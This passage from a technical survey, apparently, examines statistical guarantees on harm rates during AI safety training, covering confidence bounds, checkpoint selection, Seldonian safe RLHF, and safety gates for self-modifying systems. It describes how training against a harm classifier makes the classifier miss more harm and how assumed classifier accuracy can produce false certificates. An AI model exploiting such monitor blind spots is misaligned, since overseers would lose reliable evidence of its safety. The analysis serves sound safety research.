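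Where harm was common, sampling gave a much higher lower limit. In one setting, 10% of sampled responses were harmful, which gave a lower limit of 2.7%, while the tree search proved a lower limit of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The search had found only a few of a huge number of harmful openings, and each one it found was very improbable.

A bound of 10⁻⁴⁰ proves that harm is possible, but it is too small to matter at any realistic number of queries. A bound of 10⁻⁶ could matter for a popular request. Each result covers a single fixed prompt, and most of the experiments counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. In those experiments, the guarantee holds for the presence of listed words, not for harm as a careful person would judge it.

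A safety certificate needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, and Nazeri and colleagues offer no new one. In principle, developers could compute one from the same tree by adding up the probabilities of all the complete harmless responses found and subtracting the total from 1. This would not work well for a model that can word a refusal in thousands of ways, because its probability is spread over too many branches. Developers still depend on random samples and their labels for an upper bound.

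## Does the guarantee survive a whole training run?

A statistical guarantee still holds after a training run if the data behind it played no part in producing or choosing the model, or if the bound covers every model the developer might have chosen. During training, the policy changes at every step in response to its scores, and the developer usually keeps the version that scored best. Bounds for a fixed model therefore need adjusting, and each adjustment either requires more data or makes the bound less precise.

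### What a single training batch can prove

A training batch gives a valid bound for the policy that generated its responses, as long as the prompts are new. Earlier batches shaped that policy, but they don't influence which prompts come next, so the policy can be treated as fixed when the new prompts are drawn.

The bound is weak because batches are small. Lee and colleagues used 32 prompts per step. Averaging each prompt's responses leaves 32 independent scores, so Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is √(ln 20/64), or 0.22. Even if a yes/no classifier flags nothing in the batch, the exact upper limit on C is 8.9%.

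Pooling the batches of a 300-step run gives 9,600 prompts and a margin of about 0.012. The bound is valid because a version of Hoeffding's inequality allows each policy to depend on earlier batches. But it limits the average of C over all 300 policies, not C for the last one. If C is 2% for 270 steps and 20% for the final 30, the average is only 3.8%.

The prompts also have to be new each time. With a pool of 1,000 prompts, a run of this length would use each one about ten times, so the policy would already have trained on most of the prompts in a late batch.

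### Choosing the best checkpoint

Suppose a developer saves 300 checkpoints, tests them all on the same 1,000 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest harmful responses. Suppose also that every checkpoint has a true harm rate of 5%. If their sampling errors were independent, the selected checkpoint would typically show about 31 harmful responses. The exact 95% upper limit for that count is 4.2%, which is below the true rate.

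Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but the developer has computed 300 of them. If each limit fails independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one of just 14 is too low is 51%. Neighbouring checkpoints produce similar responses, so their errors overlap and the real chance is smaller, but the single-test bound can't be used to work out how much smaller.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) study systems that repeatedly modify themselves and adopt a change only after it passes a statistical test. In one round of a small image-classification example, they trained three candidates from the current model and picked the one with the best development accuracy, which beat the current model by 0.43 percentage points. On 25,000 newly drawn test comparisons, it was 0.02 points worse than the current model, so the system did not adopt it.

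### Dividing the error among the checkpoints

The simplest repair is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. If each of m checkpoints gets a limit that fails with probability at most δ/m, all m limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer can then choose any checkpoint for any reason. Hoeffding's margin becomes

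√(ln(m/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 1,000, the margin grows from 0.039 for one checkpoint to 0.066 for 300. The exact limit for a checkpoint with no harmful responses rises from 0.30% to 0.87%. Getting the margin back to 0.039 would take about 2,900 prompts.

This calculation assumes that the test results never influence training. Suppose the developer looks at each result before deciding how to continue. The later checkpoints then depend on the test data, and the bound has to cover every checkpoint that other results would have produced. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and training is otherwise fixed in advance, k tests allow fewer than 2^k possible checkpoints. A union bound over all of them has a margin of

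√((ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2)/(2n)).

With n = 1,000, that is 0.092 after 20 tests and 0.32 after 300. Exact scores contain more information than a pass-or-fail result, so there are far more possible histories.

Using new test prompts for each checkpoint avoids this problem. If the tester draws them after the checkpoint is final, the checkpoint can depend on all earlier results, and the union bound needs to count only the tests that took place. The developer doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance. Wu and colleagues suggest giving test number k an error probability of δ/[k(k + 1)], because these probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many tests. The margin at the 300th test is then 0.085 instead of 0.066. The bigger drawback is the amount of data, since 300 tests of 1,000 prompts each need 300,000 prompts and, if people judge the responses, 300,000 labels.

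### Bounds that allow repeated looks

A tester may also want to watch the results for one checkpoint and stop once they are clear. Ordinary limits aren't reliable in this case, because a tester who checks after every prompt has many chances to stop when the results happen to look good. A confidence sequence, which is a series of limits with one for every sample size, allows early stopping because all its limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

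One way to build such a guarantee is to treat the test as a series of bets. Let X be the base policy's harm score on a new prompt minus the checkpoint's score, so that X lies between −1 and 1 and a positive value means improvement. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on each prompt. After n prompts the bettor has

(1 + λX₁) · (1 + λX₂) · … · (1 + λXₙ).

If the checkpoint is no better than the base policy, X averages at most zero and the bettor's expected wealth never rises above one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If it were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching 1/α would have expected wealth above one. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and declare an improvement as soon as it reaches 1/α.

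With yes/no labels, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, each prompt that improves multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each that worsens halves it. Eight improvements with no worsening raise the wealth to 25.6, above the required 20. The exact test for a sample size fixed in advance needs only five, so allowing early stopping requires three more. With λ = 0.9, five improvements would be enough, but a single worsening would cut the wealth to a tenth. The tester has to choose λ before seeing the data, or spread the starting money over several values as Wu and colleagues do.

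Their experiments suggest that the value of strict error control depends on how good the proposed changes are. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, in which the task was to choose settings for numerical integration. A quick screen on eight examples adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The full method adopted none in any run and reached slightly better final performance, but used about nine times as many comparisons. A separate 5% test for each proposal, with no overall error budget, also made no errors and used fewer comparisons than the full method.

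In synthetic runs with smaller effects, the overall budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that made no difference, and the stricter tests also rejected some real improvements, which lowered final performance. A safety developer may still accept lower performance, because adopting a harmful model could be much worse than missing a slightly better one.

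Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built tests of this kind into a coding agent that modifies its own tools and a small part of its model. Each modification must pass a test that draws on a fixed error budget. On 52 software problems, the full system solved 28 with one base model, up from 24, and 34 with another, up from 29. The system also sampled several answers and repaired its own mistakes, so these gains don't show what the statistical tests contributed.

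### Small losses that add up

A developer should compare every checkpoint with the base policy, because small permitted losses between successive checkpoints can add up. Suppose a rule accepts any checkpoint whose harm rate is at most half a percentage point above the previous one's. After 20 acceptances, the harm rate could rise from 5% to 15%. If the rule instead compares each checkpoint with the base policy, no accepted checkpoint can have a harm rate more than half a point above the base policy's.

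Researchers who study medical software call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer that submits a series of slowly deteriorating diagnostic models, each worse than the last by ε/2 on either sensitivity or specificity and better by ε/4 on the other. If the losses alternate between the two measures, every pair of updates lowers both by ε/4. A policy that compared each model only with the last approved one consistently let quality decline. Policies that required each model to be acceptable compared with all previously approved models controlled the decline.

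Comparing each version only with the previous one is safe if every step requires a proven gain. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. If each adopted version has a proven gain over the last, the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of those gains, with probability at least one minus the total error budget. The steps don't have to be independent. Safety training could use the same rule, but it would stall once the remaining improvements were too small to prove with a test of practical size.

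### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

A developer who needs a guarantee only for the final model can avoid most of these corrections by testing it once on data that training never used. High-Confidence Safe RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues' method, is built around such a test. It is a Seldonian algorithm, a type that Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. The user sets a limit on undesirable behaviour and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns either a solution that breaks the limit with probability at most δ or no solution.

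The method has three stages:

- **Data split.** The algorithm divides the prompts into one set for training and another for the safety test. In one experiment the sets had 72,000 and 4,000 prompts.
- **Candidate selection.** It trains a policy for helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, as scored by a learned cost model.
- **Safety test.** The trained policy responds to the reserved prompts, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence limit on its average cost. If that limit is at most the permitted level τ, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

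The pessimistic constraint in training is

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

with

K = 4 · t/√B + 2 · t/√n.

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the size of the safety test, and t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution, about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues found the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. For a batch of 128 and a test of 4,000, K is about 0.50, so the average cost has to stay half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a margin of only 1.28/√4,000, or 0.02 standard deviations. The training margin is about 25 times as large, which leaves room for errors from small batches and from repeated use of the training prompts.

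By the theorem, the algorithm has probability at most δ of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ. It returns such a policy only if the test produces an upper limit of at most τ, which is then below the true average it is supposed to bound. The reserved prompts had no influence on the policy, so the single-model theorem applies, and this error has probability at most δ. The proof does not depend on how the policy was trained. The pessimistic constraint makes the policy more likely to pass the test but does not strengthen the guarantee.

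The theorem bounds how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, not the share of returned policies that are bad. Suppose training always produces a policy just above the limit. With δ = 0.1, about 10 of 100 runs might pass the safety test, and all 10 returned policies would break the limit. A developer can also invalidate the guarantee by retraining after each failure. If every candidate slightly exceeds the limit and independently passes with probability 10%, the chance that at least one passes within seven attempts is 52%. Using new test data for each attempt doesn't fix this unless the developer also divides δ among the attempts.

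"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but in practice the developer may then return to the base policy, which may not have been shown to meet the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same preference data as Safe RLHF. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models with versions trained by ordinary Safe RLHF, on 100 prompts per question:

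| Model and question | New method better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The harmlessness results are suggestive but not conclusive. With ties excluded, two equally harmless models would produce splits at least this uneven about 6% of the time in one comparison and about 10% in the other. The paper reports a similar trend for the smallest model but doesn't give its figures. When the cost model classified both answers as safe, the learned reward model scored the new method's answer as more helpful in 70% of cases for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

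Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee in 30 runs, training Qwen2-1.5B on sets of 1,000 prompts. Every candidate policy passed the safety test, and none of the returned policies exceeded the cost limit. The experiment therefore shows that pessimistic training kept this model under the limit, but not how well the safety test rejects a policy that exceeds it.

With Llama, they also tried stricter limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on the cost model's scale, running each method once per limit. Ordinary Safe RLHF met the first three but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. One run per limit is too few to establish a failure rate, though the result is what we would expect from the larger training margin.

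The theorem bounds the learned cost, not harm as people judge it, and that cost is less closely tied to harm here than in Safe RLHF. The new method's cost model was trained only on preference pairs, without the individual safety labels that set Safe RLHF's boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero. Pairs don't determine the overall level of the scores, so τ doesn't correspond to a known level of harm until someone compares the scores with labelled responses. Like the bounds for a fixed model, the theorem assumes that prompts after deployment resemble the test prompts.

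*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits a policy's expected risk, while a Seldonian algorithm limits the probability that the chosen policy breaks its constraint. The Seldonian guarantee is more conservative but protects better against a bad outcome in a particular run. Conformal policy control can also make an existing unsafe model fit to deploy by rejecting some of its outputs, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only accept or reject the policy it trained.

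### Averages that hide regressions

A model can pass a test of its average harm and still become worse on some prompts. Suppose the base policy answers 100 of 1,000 requests harmfully. The trained policy fixes 90 of those but gives harmful answers to 40 others that the base policy had refused. The harm rate falls from 10% to 5%, yet 4% of the requests now get harmful answers that they didn't get before. Those 40 might all concern one subject, such as medication doses.

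Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how many examples may get worse during fine-tuning. For each prompt x in a safety dataset with a known safe response y, they measure the loss of safety as

Δ = log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x),

where π₀ is the reference model and π is the model in training. A positive Δ means that the safe response has become less likely. A chance constraint requires that Δ exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the examples. The main experiments used τ = 0.1 and α = 5%, so the probability of the safe response could fall by more than about 10% on at most one example in twenty.

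Limiting the average of Δ doesn't achieve this. If Δ is never negative and averages 0.01, it can still exceed 0.1 on nearly 10% of examples. If Δ is negative on some examples, those improvements can offset losses on an even larger share.

Counting violations gives the training algorithm no gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a sloped function that is never smaller. For an example with loss Δ, the function is max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) = 10 · max(Δ, 0). Requiring its average to be at most 0.05 is the same as requiring the average of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005. In these experiments the method therefore still controls an average, but improvements count as zero and can't cancel losses. The algorithm follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient unless that would violate the constraint too quickly, in which case it makes the smallest correction that prevents this.

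They tested the method on data meant to damage safety. Three models first trained on 5,000 safe responses, then on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, half of them replaced with harmful answers. A classifier then judged responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. With sentiment classification as the task, the harm rates were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the chance constraint |
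|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept harm close to its starting level, but that level was often high. Training on the safe responses had raised Llama's harm rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and a constraint relative to that model allows a similarly high rate. The constraint also lowered accuracy on school mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the smaller Qwen model to 63% accuracy with 64% harmful answers, while the constrained version reached 27% accuracy with 36% harmful answers.

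The constraint applies to probabilities of fixed responses in the training data, estimated from small batches, so it doesn't guarantee results on new prompts. But a developer could test for regressions separately by applying the exact binomial limit to the share of new prompts on which the model got worse.

Cai and colleagues limit regressions in another way. They require a minimum gain on tasks where the current agent fails and cap the average change on tasks where it succeeds. Suppose an agent fails 20% of tasks. If a change adds 5 points to the overall average through those tasks and shifts the average reward on the other 80% by at most 4 points, the overall average rises by at least 5 − 0.8 · 4 = 1.8 points.

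Once the agent is good enough, the rule can't approve any change, even a harmless one. With an average reward of 98% and a failure rate of 2%, the agent can gain at most two points, but the rule still allows for a possible loss of up to 3.9 points. A safety rule of this form would have the same problem when little harm is left. Cai and colleagues propose replacing the fixed allowance with evidence about the losses each candidate actually causes.

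### Can a classifier approve changes forever?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what happens if a classifier has to approve an endless series of modifications to a model. Let fₙ be the probability that it accepts an unsafe modification at step n, and let aₙ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Two goals seem reasonable:

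- The sum of all fₙ is finite, so the total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all aₙ is infinite, so the system can keep improving.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a classifier can't achieve both. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a modification, meaning how probable its measured features are among safe modifications divided by how probable they are among unsafe ones. The acceptance rate for safe modifications is the average of L over unsafe modifications, counting only the accepted ones. Hölder's inequality then gives, for any q > 1,

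aₙ ≤ M · fₙ^(1 − 1/q),

where M is the average of L^q over unsafe modifications, raised to the power 1/q. As the classifier gets stricter about unsafe modifications, it also has to reject more safe ones.

Suppose the features of safe and unsafe modifications follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. For q = 3, M is e, about 2.7, and the exponent is two thirds. If the developer sets fₙ = 0.01/n², the total risk is 0.016. Adding up the inequality over all steps shows that the classifier would accept fewer than 0.46 safe modifications on average, even if every proposal were safe.

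The theorem needs four assumptions. Safe and unsafe modifications must overlap, so that no set of features occurs only among safe ones. The average that defines M must be finite for a large enough q. The two distributions must stay the same throughout. Finally, fₙ must fall at least as fast as a constant divided by n^p, for some p > 1.

The last assumption matters because some slower schedules also have a finite sum. Scrivens acknowledges that with fₙ = 1/(n · ln² n) a classifier might achieve both goals, and in the normal example it does. The best classifier's aₙ is larger than fₙ by a factor of roughly e^√(2 ln n), which grows fast enough to make the sum of aₙ infinite. Multiplying the schedule by a small constant makes the total risk as low as the developer likes without changing this result. The theorem therefore rules out combining bounded risk with unlimited improvement under many schedules,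 but not under all of them.

A separate result covers finite runs and any schedule. With N modifications, a total risk of B and means that are s standard deviations apart, the expected number of accepted safe modifications is at most

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a million modifications with B = 1 and s = 1, the limit is 87. For 300 modifications with B = 0.05, it is about 1.4 when s = 1 but about 83 when s = 3. In a run of ordinary length, the result thus depends mostly on how well the classifier can tell safe modifications from unsafe ones.

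More evidence can improve that ability. Wu and colleagues show that if the likelihood ratio of each test's evidence has a fixed upper limit, a summable error budget allows only a finite number of acceptances. Larger samples can remove that limit. Suppose a modification is unsafe if its harm rate is above 10% and clearly safe if it is at most 5%, and let test k have an error probability of 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,400 new labelled responses are enough for the first test to accept a clearly safe modification with 90% probability. The number rises to about 5,600 at the 300th test and 9,900 at the millionth. The total risk of accepting an unsafe modification stays below 5% forever, and the tests can keep accepting safe ones.

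This escape depends on accurate labels, because larger samples don't reveal harm that a classifier consistently misses.

Scrivens proposes a different way around the problem, which is to replace the classifier with a geometric check. The check applies if a model is known to be safe by a margin m, and changing its parameters by a distance d changes its relevant behaviour by at most L · d, where L is here a known constant. Every model within a distance m/L of it is then also safe. The check never accepts an unsafe modification as long as L and m are correct. But the model has to stay inside this region, so it may not keep improving forever even if the check accepts infinitely many small changes. To go further, the developer has to establish safety again at a new centre.

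Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifier gates on a robot controller with 240 parameters, and all failed to meet the two goals. One accepted 37% of unsafe modifications and 42% of safe ones, and another rejected everything after step 42. These are poor classifiers, but no fixed gate could pass the test, because any constant error rate above zero adds up to infinite risk over unlimited steps. The runs lasted only 200 to 500 steps.

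The same paper proves valid values of L for the geometric check on controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but only estimates L, with a safety factor of five, for a language model with seven billion parameters. The check found no violations over 200 training steps with 42 changes of centre. Each new centre needed another safety evaluation on a set of test prompts. When Scrivens expanded that set to 50 prompts, the evaluation caught 20 violations that a simpler one had missed. The geometric check can therefore reduce the number of safety tests, but each remaining test still relies on a finite sample to establish that a language model is safe.

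## Can one bound cover both the classifier's error and sampling error?

A single bound can cover both errors if it includes a separate term for each. Scoring more responses shrinks the term for sampling error but not the term for the classifier's error, so the developer needs other evidence to keep the second term small.

### The combined bound

Suppose a developer fixes the base policy and the trained policy before drawing n independent test prompts. Both policies answer every prompt, and the classifier scores all the answers. Let F be the observed fall in the score, meaning the base policy's average harm score minus the trained policy's. By the version of Hoeffding's inequality for paired prompts given earlier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

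C₁ − C₀ ≤ −F + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

True harm changes by C₁ − C₀ plus the gap drift, D₁ − D₀. If the drift is at most γ, then with the same probability

H₁ − H₀ ≤ −F + γ + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

F is the evidence from the test that the policy improved. The square-root term allows for an unlucky sample of prompts, and γ allows for the classifier becoming more lenient, relative to true harm, as the policy changes.

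With an observed fall of 0.25, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling allowance is 0.077, so harm has fallen if γ is below 0.173. If γ is 0.10, harm has fallen by at least 7 percentage points. Scoring 100,000 prompts instead reduces the sampling allowance to 0.008, so harm has fallen if γ is below 0.242. If γ is 0.25 or more, the bound can't show that harm has fallen, however many prompts are scored.

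### How an assumption can look like a proof

The same result gives a bound on the probability of approving a policy that is no safer than the base policy. Suppose the developer approves the trained policy only if the observed fall is at least t. If harm has not actually fallen, the true score can have fallen by at most γ, because the drift must cancel the whole improvement. An observed fall of t then requires a sampling error of at least t − γ. For t above γ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

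probability of approval ≤ exp(−n(t − γ)²/2).

With t = 0.25, γ = 0.10 and n = 1,000, this is about 1 in 77,000. With 10,000 prompts it is about 10⁻⁴⁹.

Such numbers are reliable only if γ is not set too low. In the three-response example at β = 0.01, the score falls by 0.268 while the gap grows by 0.333, so harm rises by 0.065. A developer who assumed that γ was 0.10 and tested this policy on 10,000 prompts would almost certainly see a fall above 0.25 and approve it. Under the formula, the risk of that mistake would be 10⁻⁴⁹. With the true drift of 0.333, t − γ is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee at any sample size.

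The exponential term covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. A report that gives the final probability without explaining where γ came from therefore leaves out the part most likely to be wrong.

### Deriving γ from a divergence bound

A consistency condition can only assume a value for γ, but a limit on how far the policy has moved can supply one. The gap D is the average of h − c, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier limits how much any average can change. It gives

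γ = √(χ² · Var₀(h − c)),

where Var₀ is the variance over the base policy's responses. People can estimate that variance by labelling a random sample of those responses before training.

In the three-response example, h − c is −0.03 for refusals, 0.05 for overt answers and 1 for missed ones. Its standard deviation on the base policy is 0.145. At β = 0.1, χ² is 0.39, so γ is 0.091, and the score falls by 0.258. Observing exactly this fall in a test with 1,000 prompts would show that harm fell by at least 9 points, while the actual fall is 26 points. At β = 0.01, the formula gives γ = 0.36, slightly above the true drift, and correctly provides no guarantee.

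For an observed fall of 0.25 and 1,000 prompts, χ² can be at most 1.4. The runs by Lee and colleagues moved the policy so far that χ² was at least 500 billion. A divergence bound therefore can't give a useful γ for that kind of training. The alternative is to measure the gap on the trained policy.

### Correcting the score with labels

Prediction-powered inference, the correction described earlier, adds the average of h − c over a random labelled sample to the classifier's average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For a simple average, it matches the difference estimator, an older tool from survey sampling. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies with auxiliary data, explains that the large set of scores makes the estimate precise and the labelled sample removes bias.

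With N scored responses and n labelled ones, drawn separately, the variance of the estimate is

Var(c)/N + Var(h − c)/n.

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the classifier is, but it does require that the classifier learned nothing from the labels used to correct it. For a developer who has few labels and wants to use them for both training and correction, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes training the predictor on part of the labelled data, correcting it on the rest, and rotating the parts. This gave more precise results than setting aside one fixed part for training.

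Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to turn the estimate into a limit by dividing the permitted error probability between the two averages. With 100,000 scored responses, the average score needs very little of it. The correction is much less certain. Since h − c lies between −1 and 1, the one-sided Hoeffding margin for 200 labels at 95% confidence is

√(2 ln 20/200) = 0.17.

That is twice the margin of 0.087 from the same 200 harm labels without the classifier, because harm labels range only from 0 to 1. So with Hoeffding's inequality, adding the classifier's scores makes the result less precise, even if the classifier is excellent.

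The problem gets worse when the developer wants to compare two policies. With 200 separately drawn labels for each policy, the Hoeffding margin for the drift is 0.24. If the score fell by 0.25, the developer could not prove that harm fell, even if the labels showed no drift. Used without the classifier, the same 400 labels have a margin of 0.12, so a fall of 0.25 in the harm labels themselves would be enough to prove that harm fell.

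### Tighter limits on the correction

Suppose a yes/no classifier flags 5,000 of a trained policy's 100,000 responses. People label 200 random responses and find 16 harmful. The classifier flagged 10 of those 16, missed the other 6, and flagged none of the harmless ones. The corrected estimate of H is the 5% flag rate plus the 3% missed (6 of 200), or 8%. The table gives upper limits at 95% confidence. For methods that use the average score, 0.1 percentage points of the 5% error probability go to that average and the remaining 4.9 to the correction.

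| Method | Upper limit on H |
|---|---|
| Score plus correction, Hoeffding | 25.6% |
| Score plus correction, empirical Bernstein | 20.2% |
| Labels alone, Hoeffding | 16.7% |
| Labels alone, exact binomial | 11.9% |
| Score plus exact limit on passed harm | 11.1% |

The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter when the variance of h − c is low, as it is here because h − c is zero for 194 of the 200 responses. But the bound also includes a term for rare values that the sample missed, and with 200 labels that term is 0.09. With 2,000 labels in the same proportions, the bound's margin falls to 0.019, compared with 0.055 for Hoeffding.

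The method in the last row mostly avoids this problem. Caught harm can't exceed C, so H is at most C plus passed harm. Passed harm is a yes/no outcome, so it has an exact binomial limit. Six cases in 200 give a limit of 5.9%, and the limit on C is 5.2%. The method doesn't subtract false alarms from C, so its limit on H is too high if the classifier flags many harmless responses.

The main algorithms of Angelopoulos and colleagues rely on the central limit theorem. In this example they would give a limit of 10.0%, compared with 11.2% from the labels alone under the same approximation. Both limits are lower than the exact ones, but they can fail when harm is rare, as a t interval does when the sample contains no harm. The paper also provides versions that hold at any sample size.

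### Training makes the score less useful for measurement

The number of labels the classifier saves depends on the ratio of Var(h − c) to Var(h). If harm is rare and the classifier raises no false alarms, this ratio is roughly the share of harm that the classifier misses. A classifier that misses a tenth of all harm therefore reduces the number of labels needed by about 90%, while one that misses two thirds reduces it by only about a third.

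Training against the classifier tends to raise this share. In one of the WildGuard runs described earlier, it rose from a tenth to two thirds, according to one reference judge's labels. Using a classifier as a reward can therefore make it much less useful for measurement, even as the policy becomes safer.

The correction can even add noise. In the three-response example at β = 0.01, nearly all responses are refusals or missed answers, and h − c is −0.03 for the former and 1 for the latter. Its variance is 6% higher than that of the harm labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the score by a weight λ in both averages. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. When N is very large, the variance is lowest at

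λ = Cov(h, c)/Var(c).

The method chooses λ from the data. In large samples, its intervals are no wider than intervals computed from labels alone, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance whether the classifier is still informative.

### Labelling the most suspicious responses

Human labeling is more informative when it focuses on the responses most likely to contain passed harm. Suppose a second classifier splits the passed responses from the example into two groups. The doubtful group makes up 10% of all responses, and 28% of it is harmful. The clear group makes up 85%, and about 0.24% of it is harmful. Across both groups, passed harm is still 3% of all responses.

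With 200 random labels, the standard error of the estimated passed harm is 1.2 percentage points. If people instead label 100 responses from each group and weight each group's harm rate by the group's size, the standard error falls to 0.6 points. Random labeling would need about four times as many labels to match that. The weights keep the estimate right on average. Without them, the doubtful group would count for half of the result instead of about a tenth.

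Lee and colleagues used this kind of design in their audit, with groups defined by the verdicts of Jev and Qwen3Guard.

Concentrating labels on suspicious responses doesn't necessarily improve a worst-case limit. If the audit finds 28 harmful responses in the doubtful group and none in the clear group, exact limits for the two groups add up to 6.9% passed harm, which is higher than the 5.9% limit from the 200 random labels. Even if all 100 labels in the clear group find no harm, the harm rate there could still be as high as 3.6%. Because that group is so large, this possibility accounts for much of the total. Concentrating on suspicious responses helps most when the aim is an accurate estimate. A guarantee also requires many labels on responses that look safe, including those that both classifiers passed.

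### Certifying what a score lets through

A developer can use labels to establish how much harm there is among the outputs a classifier approves, rather than to correct the average score. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that chooses among candidate actions.

The method runs the classifier on a labelled dataset and calculates how often an action is unsafe given each classifier output. If the classifier calls 5,000 labelled responses harmless and 40 of them are harmful, the estimated risk for that output is 0.8%. Because training also uses this dataset, the method adds a margin to the estimate, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The system may then choose only actions whose adjusted risk is below the user's threshold. If there are none, it uses a default action, such as a refusal.

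The theorem bounds the probability that the chosen action breaks a constraint, given the classifier's output. It requires a large enough adjustment and labelled data that resemble the inputs the system will receive. In the language experiment, the system chose among 16 answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the measured violation rates stayed below the chosen thresholds. But the labels came from a pretrained cost model, so the guarantee covers the small classifier's errors relative to that cost model and does not cover the cost model's own errors about harm.

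Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much labelled data the method needs to reach a given error rate. The limit grows as the inverse of the error rate raised to the power of the input's dimension. With ten dimensions, halving the error rate multiplies the limit by about a thousand, and a text prompt usually has many more dimensions. The method may need much less data than the limit, but the theorem gives little reason to expect that for language models.

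Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify a training set. They work with recorded runs of simulated robots, where a run counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. A learned score ranks the runs, and the system imitates only those above a threshold. To set the threshold, the method labels 200 random runs and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of runs.
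2. Use an exact test to check whether the labelled runs above the threshold show that at most a share α of the selected runs is unsafe.
3. If the test succeeds, try the next, more lenient threshold. Stop at the first failure and return the last threshold that passed.

If even the strictest threshold fails the test, the method issues no certificate. With α = 25% and δ = 10%, about 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall above the strictest threshold, and it passes if at most four of them are unsafe.

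The probability of certifying a set with too many unsafe runs is at most δ. The developer doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds, because a false certificate requires passing the test at the first threshold whose selected set has too many unsafe runs, and the probability of that is at most δ.

The guarantee comes from the clean calibration sample and doesn't depend on the quality of the score. When Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the comparisons used to train the score, the rate of false certificates never exceeded δ. A poor score leads to fewer certificates because it ranks too many unsafe runs near the top. Even with the normal score, the method certified only 4 of 15 tasks.

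A policy trained on certified data can still be unsafe, because the certificate covers only the data. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the 25% target, yet the trained policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. A similar certificate for a language model could show that few of the selected training responses are harmful, but the developer would still have to test what the trained model writes. Haroon and Fleming tested their policies separately, using 2,000 new runs of each policy and an empirical Bernstein bound, and certified that the average cost was within budget on 10 of the 15 tasks.

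They also calculate how many labels are needed to certify a weighted version of the selected data. If training multiplies each run's weight by a factor between 1/e² and e² (about 7.4), a bound that holds for any distribution needs about 6,700 labels instead of 200. The increase comes from the wider range of possible values, much as a wider range doubled the Hoeffding margin for h − c.

A "certified" guarantee can also lack any correction for the classifier's error. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) subtracts from the reward a fixed penalty λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε, because the penalty for a larger violation would exceed any possible gain in reward. But the cost is a learned score that agrees with human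 safety judgments about 92% of the time, so a small ε doesn't imply a small excess of true harm. The theorem also applies to the exact optimum, which training only approximates.

### Label error as a third term

All these corrections assume that a label gives the true value of h. Let L be the average label that annotators would give to a policy's responses. True harm then splits into three parts,

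H = C + (L − C) + (H − L),

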